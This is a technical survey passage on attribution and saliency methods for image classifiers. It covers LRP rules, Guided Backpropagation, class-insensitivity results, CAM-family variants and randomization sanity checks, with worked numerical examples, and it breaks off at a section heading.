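In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) later rewrote fourteen methods as different ways of sharing out the terms of a Taylor expansion. The expansion approximates a function by a sum of terms, some involving one input and others the product of several. They proposed three criteria for a good method: a small approximation error, a correct assignment of the terms, and an unbiased baseline. In their benchmarks on MNIST and ImageNet, methods that met more of the criteria tended to perform better.

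In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) refined the idea with an imaginary classifier for study rooms. Its score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The book adds 3 on its own and the three objects together add another 2, so the score is 5 when all are present. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving the book 3 plus 2/3 and the desk and lamp 2/3 each, for a total of 5. Occlusion-1 gives each object the full joint effect, so its values of 5, 2 and 2 add up to 9.

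Deng and colleagues (2023) judge methods by how they allocate such effects. An input should receive all of its own effect, and a joint effect should be divided fully, and only, among the inputs that take part in it. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the Shapley value all satisfy these criteria. The analysis doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no Taylor expansion exists, so Deng and colleagues use softplus networks as a stand-in.

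Methods that satisfy these principles can still give different attributions, because the principles don't determine how to split a joint effect among the inputs. For the function x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each input ½, while integrated gradients gives x₁ ⅔ and x₂ ⅓.

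## Propagation rules that keep only positive signals

On ReLU networks, the ε-rule gives the same speckled maps as gradient times input. Several popular methods produce cleaner maps by discarding negative values during the backward pass. LRP's positive-only rule drops negative contributions, while Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation drop negative gradients. However, many of these cleaner maps hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

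### The positive-only rule

The positive-only rule, which most papers call the z⁺-rule, works like the ε-rule but divides a unit's relevance among the positive contributions alone. With Rⱼ for the relevance of unit j and zᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i, as before, input i receives

z⁺ᵢⱼ / (Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where z⁺ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example network from the previous section, with x = (2, 1), h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3 and S = 2·h₁ + h₂ = 5, the rule works like this:

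1. Both hidden units contributed positively to S, so h₁ receives 2 and h₂ receives 3, as before.
2. Inside h₁, x₁ contributed +2 and x₂ contributed −1. The rule ignores the −1, so x₁ receives all 2.
3. Inside h₂, the contributions were 2 and 1, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 1.

The map is (4, 1), whereas the ε-rule gave (6, −1). Setting x₂ to zero would raise the logit from 5 to 6, so the second pixel is evidence against the class, but the map marks it as evidence for the class. The values still add up to 5, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

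Three lines of work arrived at the positive-only rule, which is a special case of a rule in the original LRP paper. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces one intractable Taylor expansion of the whole network with a small expansion for each unit. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports that Deep Taylor Decomposition gives the same maps as the positive-only rule on ReLU networks.

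The third is Excitation Backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They imagine a random walk that starts at the output and steps down one layer at a time, choosing among the positively weighted inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the example, the walk goes to h₁ with probability 2/5 and then always to x₁, or to h₂ with probability 3/5 and then to x₁ with probability 2/3. So it ends at x₁ with probability 0.8 and at x₂ with probability 0.2. These probabilities equal (4, 1) divided by the logit.

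The αβ-rule is more general. It shares out positive and negative contributions separately, so that input i receives

(α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1,

where z⁺ⱼ and z⁻ⱼ are the sums of the unit's positive and negative contributions. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. (Some papers write the condition as α + β = 1, which makes β negative.) Suppose a unit has contributions of +10 and −9, so that its weighted sum is only 1. The ε-rule passes back 10 and −9 times the unit's relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule passes back 2 and −1 times the relevance, and the positive-only rule passes back 1 and 0. Near-cancellations like this are common in deep networks, and the αβ-rule stops them from blowing up. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, but α = 1 was more stable on the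 deeper GoogleNet.

The first layer needs its own rule because preprocessing can make pixel values negative. One common rule measures each pixel's contribution relative to the possible value that would make the unit's sum lowest. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance if a bright one would have lowered the sum.

### Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation are ordinary backpropagation with a different step at each ReLU. Instead of checking whether the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, Deconvolution lets the incoming gradient through if that gradient is itself positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

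| Unit's input in the forward pass | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes the methods by where the information used for masking comes from. The plain gradient uses information from the layers below, Deconvolution uses information from the layers above, and Guided Backpropagation uses both.

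Neither method changes the weights, so a map can still contain negative values. In the example network, both hidden units are active and both receive positive gradients, so all three methods give (3, −1).

Deconvolution gets much of its information about the image from the positions of the maximum values in the max-pooling layers. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced Guided Backpropagation, found that the method worked equally well without these positions, while Deconvolution failed completely.

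### Why the class stops mattering

Suppose the example network has a second class with the logit T = −h₁ + 2·h₂, which equals 5 at x = (2, 1), the same as S. Gradient times input gives (6, −1) for S and (2, 3) for T, so the first pixel scores higher for S and the second scores higher for T. The positive-only rule gives (4, 1) for S and (3.3, 1.7) for T, so the first pixel scores well above the second for both classes.

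No choice of output weights could change that order. All the relevance that reaches h₁ goes to x₁, while the relevance that reaches h₂ is split, with two thirds going to x₁ and one third to x₂. As long as the relevance arriving at the hidden units is positive, x₂ receives at most a third of it.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this restriction tightens with every layer. Each backward step of the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix without negative entries. Each column shows how one unit divides its relevance. When two such matrices are multiplied, every column of the product is a non-negative combination of the first matrix's columns, so it lies in the cone they span. The cone therefore narrows with each multiplication, and in the limit all columns point the same way. The product then has rank 1, so it turns every input vector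 into a multiple of one fixed vector. As a result, the layers near the output can change only the scale or sign of the map, and normalizing the map for display removes the scale.

Repeated multiplication by one small matrix, A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], shows how fast this can happen. The last two columns of the table start with all the relevance on one of two units and give the percentages that end up on each:

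| Layers | Product | Cosine between columns | Start at first unit | Start at second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 0.80 | 67 / 33 | 33 / 67 |
| 2 | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | 0.976 | 56 / 44 | 44 / 56 |
| 3 | [[14, 13], [13, 14]] | 0.997 | 52 / 48 | 48 / 52 |

The theorem also covers different matrices at each layer, provided that they approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. It concerns infinitely long products, so its practical importance depends on how fast they converge. In simulations, products of random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, a network with 16 weight layers, converged to within floating-point accuracy after seven multiplications. Those simulations ignored the spatial layout of convolutions. Filters that cover a single position don't mix relevance between positions, so the relevance converges only within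 each position. Larger, overlapping filters also make it converge across the image, but more slowly than fully connected layers do.

Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images.

The random-logit test uses the similarity index SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, meaning the two maps were almost identical. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, the normalized positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by a total of only 0.000371.

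Sixt and colleagues used a second measurement, cosine similarity convergence, to find where in the network the information disappears. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with a random vector and propagated it backwards using the method's own rule. They then repeated this with another random vector and computed the cosine between the two results at every earlier layer. They used five random vectors for each image and followed 1,000 paths in all. Every modified propagation method except DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99 at some layer. For the positive-only rule, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The ε-rule didn't converge, as expected, because it is equal to gradient times input.

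Allowing negative relevance helps only if there is enough of it. The αβ-rule still converged with the popular setting α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5, β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps became noisier. The rule therefore seems to involve a trade-off between clean maps and class information.

DeepLIFT can also keep positive and negative contributions separate, but it avoids this convergence because the two streams mix. When a contribution passes back through a negative weight, its sign changes and it moves to the other stream. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between the streams. Each stream then became a product of matrices with entries of a single sign, and the altered DeepLIFT converged as predicted.

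The theorem covers fewer methods than the measurements do. Sixt and colleagues had only a partly empirical argument for PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal in each layer's inputs from data. The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation either, because applying a ReLU to the gradient makes the backward pass non-linear.

### Guided Backpropagation as partial image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains Guided Backpropagation differently. It starts with an untrained network with one convolutional layer of many random filters and a fully connected layer with random weights. For each patch of the image, the plain gradient is the sum of the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by its weight in the logit.

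In an untrained network, Guided Backpropagation reproduces the input image for every class. A filter responds to an image patch only if its dot product with the patch is positive. Averaging many responding filters cancels out everything except the patch's pattern, so the average resembles the patch. In the plain gradient, the logit's weights on these filters have random signs, so the patch's pattern cancels out too, leaving noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, so the sum of the rest resembles the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image.

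Deconvolution doesn't use information about which filters responded, so it produces noise in the same network. If the network has max-pooling, however, the positions that pooling selects mostly belong to filters that responded, so Deconvolution also recovers the image, with some texture-like artefacts.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. Small filters are therefore essential to the effect. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

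Unlike random filters, trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and later layers filter out more, so a trained network recovers only part of the image. This filtering hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues loaded the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but left the fully connected layers random, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby". The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

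They compared the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images and found a much larger average distance for the plain gradient than for either of the other methods. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) nevertheless lists the plain gradient among the methods that ignore the class. Both papers cite the same 2016 study by Mahendran and Vedaldi in support. They may use different standards, since two speckled maps can differ at almost every pixel and still cover the same object.

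Gu and colleagues blame the insensitivity on the ReLU states and max-pooling positions, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their evidence is stronger because the ε-rule uses the same states and positions without converging.

Despite these findings, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. The high resolution makes the heatmaps more plausible, but Nie and colleagues' results suggest that much of the detail comes from the image rather than the classifier's decision.

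### Composite LRP

LRP's developers had noticed that the positive-only rule was weak at telling classes apart. Their remedy was to use different rules in different parts of the network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual recipe:

- the ε-rule, with a very small ε, in the fully connected layers near the output
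- the αβ-rule, with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers
- a special rule in the first layer, often the "flat" rule, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs

They tested this composite on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, and on ImageNet, where each image has one label. For each map, they computed the share of positive relevance inside the box around the labelled object:

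| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 1 | 54% | 69% |
| ε-rule with negligible ε in all layers | 48% | 63% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 47% | 71% |
| Positive-only rule in all layers | 40% | 70% |
| Uniform map | 32% | 55% |

On Pascal VOC, the composite clearly scores best and the positive-only rule scores worst of the real methods, as one would expect if that rule highlights every object regardless of class. On ImageNet, where finding the only labelled object is enough, the positive-only rule and Guided Backpropagation do slightly better than this composite, but it overtakes both if small objects are given more weight. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform the other methods, but the ImageNet results support that only with the extra weighting or with other composite settings.

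Composite maps can also show evidence against a class. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by LRP's developers, a composite applied to an age classifier showed a man's baldness as evidence for both "0–2" and "60+" and as evidence against "25–32", which the positive-only rule could not have shown.

Sixt and colleagues found that the composite only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the ε-rule carries class information through the fully connected layers, but convergence starts as soon as the αβ-rule replaces it. From then on, changing the class can strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but not change which details stand out within a region. On ResNet-50, even this effect largely disappears, because an averaging layer sends the same signal to every position of the last 7 by 7 grid, and a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across a grid that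 small.

### Contrastive variants

Contrastive methods subtract a map for the opposite of the class, such as "not zebra", and keep only the positive differences. Gu and colleagues construct the opposite either by dividing the class's score equally among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the class's own weights in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues had already used reversed weights for Excitation Backprop. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, their ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map mostly highlighted the elephant.

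In the two-class example, the opposite of S is T, so the contrastive map for S is (4, 1) minus (3.3, 1.7), with the negative value set to zero:

| Method | Map for S | Map for T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ε-rule | (6, −1) | (2, 3) |
| Positive-only rule | (4, 1) | (3.3, 1.7) |
| Composite: ε-rule at the output, positive-only below | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Contrastive, other classes as the opposite | (0.7, 0) | (0, 0.7) |

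The composite improves T's map, but only the contrastive version ranks the second pixel first. The contrastive map, however, now shows which pixels favour one class over the other, and its values no longer add up to the logit.

Gu and colleagues tested their variants on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by covering a 9 by 9 patch around each map's highest point and recording the fall in the class's score:

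| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP, mainly positive-only | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Both contrastive variants beat ordinary LRP, but only slightly on VGG-16, where Guided Backpropagation beat them all. Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, so it could hardly have won if the test measured how well a map singles out the class, as Gu and colleagues say it does. On images with one main object, the test mostly rewards finding a sensitive spot on that object. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that contrastive maps for similar classes remain similar.

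Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive methods respond more to the class, but object that the backward pass still converges. Gu and colleagues' method subtracts two almost identical maps, leaving a very small difference. In the matrix example, the maps after three layers are (14, 13) and (13, 14), so the difference is (1, −1). Zhang and colleagues introduce negative values only at the final layer. Sixt and colleagues argue that adding more fully connected layers would make those maps insensitive to the class again.

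### The case for keeping these methods

LRP has stayed in use despite the criticism. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) chose it because it assigns relevance to individual neurons, has stable open-source software, and achieved high faithfulness in many studies. LRP's developers also defend it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues dispute the use of network randomization to rank methods, and report that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants beat gradient methods in tests that blurred the highlighted patches. Their objection doesn't apply to the random-logit test, which leaves the network unchanged. Their blurring results are also compatible with the random-logit results, because a map can find the pixels that matter for the predicted class and still look the same for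 every other class.

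## Class-activation methods

Class-activation maps usually differ clearly between classes, unlike positive-only maps, but they are much coarser. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on these methods and write the common form as h(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of a late layer, αₖ is its weight for the class, and h is usually a ReLU. Most variants differ in how they choose the weights, but several of these choices are equivalent on ResNet-50.

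### From feature maps to a heatmap

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs a network with a particular ending. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, aₖ. One linear layer then computes the logit from these averages:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

CAM uses the same weights to add up the feature maps themselves. Suppose there are two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, with weights of 3 and −1 and no bias:

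| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| CAM | 12 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The logit is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is also the average of the CAM values. Each CAM value divided by 4 is therefore that position's exact contribution to the logit.

VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so CAM can't explain it as it stands. Someone has to replace those layers with pooling and retrain the network, which raised its classification error from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent in a comparison by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Their own method gets the weights from gradients and leaves the network alone:

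1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the logit to that layer. This gives a derivative, ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, for every position of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z positions of each feature map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and apply a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values.

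In the example, each position has a weight of 1/4 in its feature map's average, so the derivatives are 3/4 everywhere in the first feature map and −1/4 everywhere in the second. The weighted sums at the four positions are 3, 1, 1.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the last one to zero.

The ReLU removes positions where the evidence counts against the class. Without it, Grad-CAM's error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the signs of the derivatives to show the evidence against the class. In the example, this would leave only the bottom right position, with a value of 0.5.

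### How the variants choose their weights

- **Grad-CAM++** ignores negative derivatives and takes a weighted sum of the positive ones. The usual software gives each derivative g the coefficient 1/(2 + g·ΣA), where ΣA is the total of the feature map.
- **XGrad-CAM**, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), averages the derivatives but weights each position by its share of the feature map's total. A derivative at a position where the feature map is zero therefore has no effect.
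- **HiResCAM**, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging. It multiplies every value in a feature map by its own derivative and adds up the products over the feature maps.
- **LayerCAM** does the same as HiResCAM after setting negative derivatives to zero.
- **Ablation-CAM**, from Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, sets one feature map at a time to zero. The weight is the resulting fall in the logit, divided by the original logit.
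- **Score-CAM**, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask. The weight is the class's score when the network processes the masked image.

The first four methods need about as much computation as Grad-CAM, which takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Ablation-CAM reruns the layers after the chosen one for every feature map. Score-CAM reruns the whole network for every feature map, which means 512 forward passes on VGG-16 and 2,048 on ResNet-50. Group-CAM reduces the number of passes by masking the image with groups of similar feature maps (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, *Fusion-CAM*, 2026).

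Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the Grad-CAM++ coefficients for 10,000 images on VGG-16 and found nearly all of them close to ½. A constant coefficient disappears when software scales the map, so Grad-CAM++ is effectively Grad-CAM without the negative derivatives. A few coefficients were far from ½, with the most extreme below −1,000,000, because the denominator can approach zero. Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation because the equation it uses to determine a unique set of coefficients has infinitely many solutions.

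Some programs that drop negative derivatives are still labelled Grad-CAM, so results reported for "Grad-CAM" in two papers may come from different methods.

### Why four methods coincide on ResNet-50

ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so its logit is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b.

The derivative with respect to any value in feature map k is therefore wₖ/Z, whatever the position and whatever the image. Three methods then have nothing left to disagree about:

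- Grad-CAM averages a constant, so its weight is wₖ/Z.
- XGrad-CAM takes a weighted average of the same constant, which is also wₖ/Z.
- HiResCAM multiplies every value in the feature map by wₖ/Z.

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the weighted sums in Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM at the last convolutional layer equal the CAM map divided by Z, the number of spatial positions in that layer. Scaling the maps for display removes the factor of Z, so they can differ only in whether a program applies the final ReLU. Draelos and Carin prove the equality for CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves it for CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM. A benchmark that includes all four on ResNet-50 is therefore repeating the same method, and the equality also holds for DenseNet and GoogLeNet.

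The derivative of the class's probability, like that of its logit, is constant over each feature map, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree with one another when they use the probability. But their common weight is then proportional to wₖ minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights for that feature map. The resulting map shows what favours the class over its competitors, which CAM doesn't show. Finer-CAM, one of the newer methods in the 2026 review, makes such a comparison by design, explaining the difference between the logits of two similar classes.

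Other variants differ from CAM even with this ending:

- LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ drop every feature map with a negative weight. Desai and Ramaswamy state that Grad-CAM++ is equivalent to Grad-CAM on ResNet and Inception, but this overlooks the dropped feature maps.
- Ablation-CAM's weight is wₖaₖ/S, because removing a feature map removes its whole contribution. A strongly active feature map therefore counts twice, once in the weight and once in the sum. Dividing the fall in the logit by the feature map's total instead would give wₖ/Z again. The original version scored almost the same as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 in Desai and Ramaswamy's tests, but its maps are not identical.
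- Score-CAM's weights come from masked images, and no formula ties them to wₖ. If the weight is a probability, it also can't be negative, so no feature map can count against the class.

### Where the methods separate

Suppose a second network has the same two feature maps but no pooling. Its linear layer has a separate weight for each position. In the same order as before, the weights are 0, 2, 0 and 1 for the first feature map and 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 for the second. The logit is 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. The top left position has a weight of zero in both feature maps, so nothing there can affect the logit.

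The derivatives still average 0.75 and −0.25. Grad-CAM therefore draws exactly the same map as for the first network, with its highest value at the top left. The table gives each method's values after the ReLU, scaled to a maximum of 1:

| Method | First network (pooling) | Second network (a weight for each position) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0 | not defined |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0 |
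| XGrad-CAM | 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| HiResCAM | 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| LayerCAM | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1, 0.42, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.38, 0.5, 0 |

On the second network, the methods that assign one weight to a whole feature map all highlight the top left, and the two that weight each position separately don't.

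VGG-16's fully connected layers contain ReLUs, so the derivatives depend on the image as well as the position. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) point out in *DD-CAM* that feature maps also interact in such layers, whereas in ResNet-50 each contributes independently. On VGG-16, the effect of removing one feature map can therefore depend on which others are present, but Ablation-CAM only measures the effect with all the others in place. DD-CAM searches for a small set of feature maps that preserves the predicted class and from which none can be removed without changing that class.

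The other complication is a max-pooling layer between VGG-16's last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers. Only the largest of every four values passes through this layer and can have a nonzero derivative, so at most 49 of the 196 positions in each feature map can contribute to a HiResCAM or LayerCAM map. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by the average derivative, so every active position can contribute, which makes its maps smoother.

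The same difference occurs at earlier layers of ResNet-50. The convolutions and ReLUs after those layers make the derivative vary across positions, so the proof of equality no longer applies.

### The objection to averaging

Draelos and Carin argue that Grad-CAM's averaging can highlight places the network didn't use, as it does in the second example. Because averaging gives each feature map a single weight, the weighted map must keep the original's pattern or reverse all its signs, even when the derivatives would strengthen one position and cancel another. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, as if the network had used them to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

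For a network with a single linear layer after the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM gives each position's exact contribution to the logit. Draelos and Carin measured how far HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps were from these contributions on photographs from Pascal VOC. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, which follows from its definition. Grad-CAM's distance was substantial, ranging from about 0.6 to 3 depending on the network and the class.

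The objection does not apply to the standard versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where Grad-CAM is exactly as faithful as HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin had to use variants without global average pooling to make the two methods differ. They also acknowledge that neither method is guaranteed to be faithful on VGG-16.

Each value in a late feature map depends on a large part of the image, so the exact contribution of a grid position is not the exact contribution of the pixels underneath it. The top right value, for example, may reflect something further to the left. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial relationships. This assumption is reasonable, though their proof doesn't cover it.

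Grad-CAM's wider maps can make it more useful for segmentation, though not more faithful. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps usually judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The highlights also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects.

HiResCAM also connects the class-activation methods to the other two families. Applied to the pixels, it is gradient times input. At any later layer of a ReLU network, it multiplies activations by gradients and sums the products over the feature maps. Because of the cancellation in LRP's ε-rule, this sum equals the total relevance at each position in that layer. On ResNet-50, stopping LRP's ε-rule at the last convolutional layer and applying a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, therefore gives the Grad-CAM map.

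### What enlargement adds

A map from ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid has only 49 independent values. Enlarging it to 224 by 224 gives 50,176 pixel values, but each is a weighted average of at most four grid values. In the example, interpolation gives a value of 2 halfway between the top left value of 3 and the top right value of 1, whatever the image shows there.

Each grid value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't trace the outline of a smaller object. The smooth edges of the blobs come from the interpolation. The highest point of the enlarged map always lies at or next to one of the 49 grid positions. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid of 14 by 14. Even so, Selvaraju and colleagues found that segmentations based on such maps missed thin bicycles, and they suspected that the resolution was too low.

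Changing the weights doesn't make the grid finer. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM add up the same feature maps and have the same resolution if they use the same layer, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM as precise at the pixel level and Score-CAM as working on regions. Augmented Grad-CAM adds information by combining maps of several transformed copies of the image. Shifting the image, for example, moves it relative to the grid and produces 49 different values.

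### Choosing a layer

The other way to get a finer map is to use an earlier layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to parts of objects and its feature maps still show where those parts are. On AlexNet and VGG-16, Grad-CAM located the object less accurately the earlier the layer. On a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the feature maps changed dimensions.

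Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur all over an image. An edge on the object may support the class while one in the background is irrelevant, but Grad-CAM gives both the same weight because they belong to the same feature map. LayerCAM can weight them differently, and users often merge its maps from early and late layers to combine fine detail with class information. Relevance-CAM calculates the weights with LRP instead of gradients, which become noisy in earlier layers. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if they don't target the class well.

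A comparison of class-activation methods should therefore state the layer as well as the network. On ResNet-50, four of the methods are identical at the last layer, but at an earlier layer CAM is undefined and the other three can differ.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to a Grad-CAM map by enlarging it to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation map. This takes one more backward pass, all the way to the pixels. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the resulting map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but not the dog.

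Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers maps for images with two kinds of object and asked which class each map was for. The workers answered correctly 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone.

The improvement comes from the Grad-CAM factor. Guided Grad-CAM can show which part of the image supports "tiger cat", at the resolution of the Grad-CAM grid. The stripes within that part are much less informative, because Guided Backpropagation would highlight them for "dog" too, and multiplying by the Grad-CAM map for "dog" only hides them.

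## Sanity checks that randomize the network or the labels

If two networks work differently, a faithful method should usually produce different maps for them. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea in 2018. One replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. A method that still produces the same map can't help people debug the network or find out what it learned. The tests became very popular, and critics have since found faults in the original experiments and in how people use the results.

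### The two tests

Cascading randomization starts at the layer that outputs the logits and works down towards the image. At each step, one more layer gets random weights and the saliency method produces a new map of the same image. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3 in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomized a single layer and left the rest as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

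The label test compares the saliency maps of two networks on the same test images. One network is trained on the true labels. The other is trained on shuffled labels until its predictions match them for more than 95 per cent of the training images. This second network has memorized its training set and does no better than chance on new images.

They measured similarity with the Spearman correlation of signed values and of absolute values, SSIM, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of a map. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

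| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the sanity checks and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with completely random weights.

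Whether Grad-CAM passed depended on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for the two methods that failed. This may be a side effect of enlarging its heatmaps, because the SSIM calculation used windows five pixels wide, and any two smooth heatmaps look nearly uniform, and so alike, within such a small window.

### How the image dominates the product

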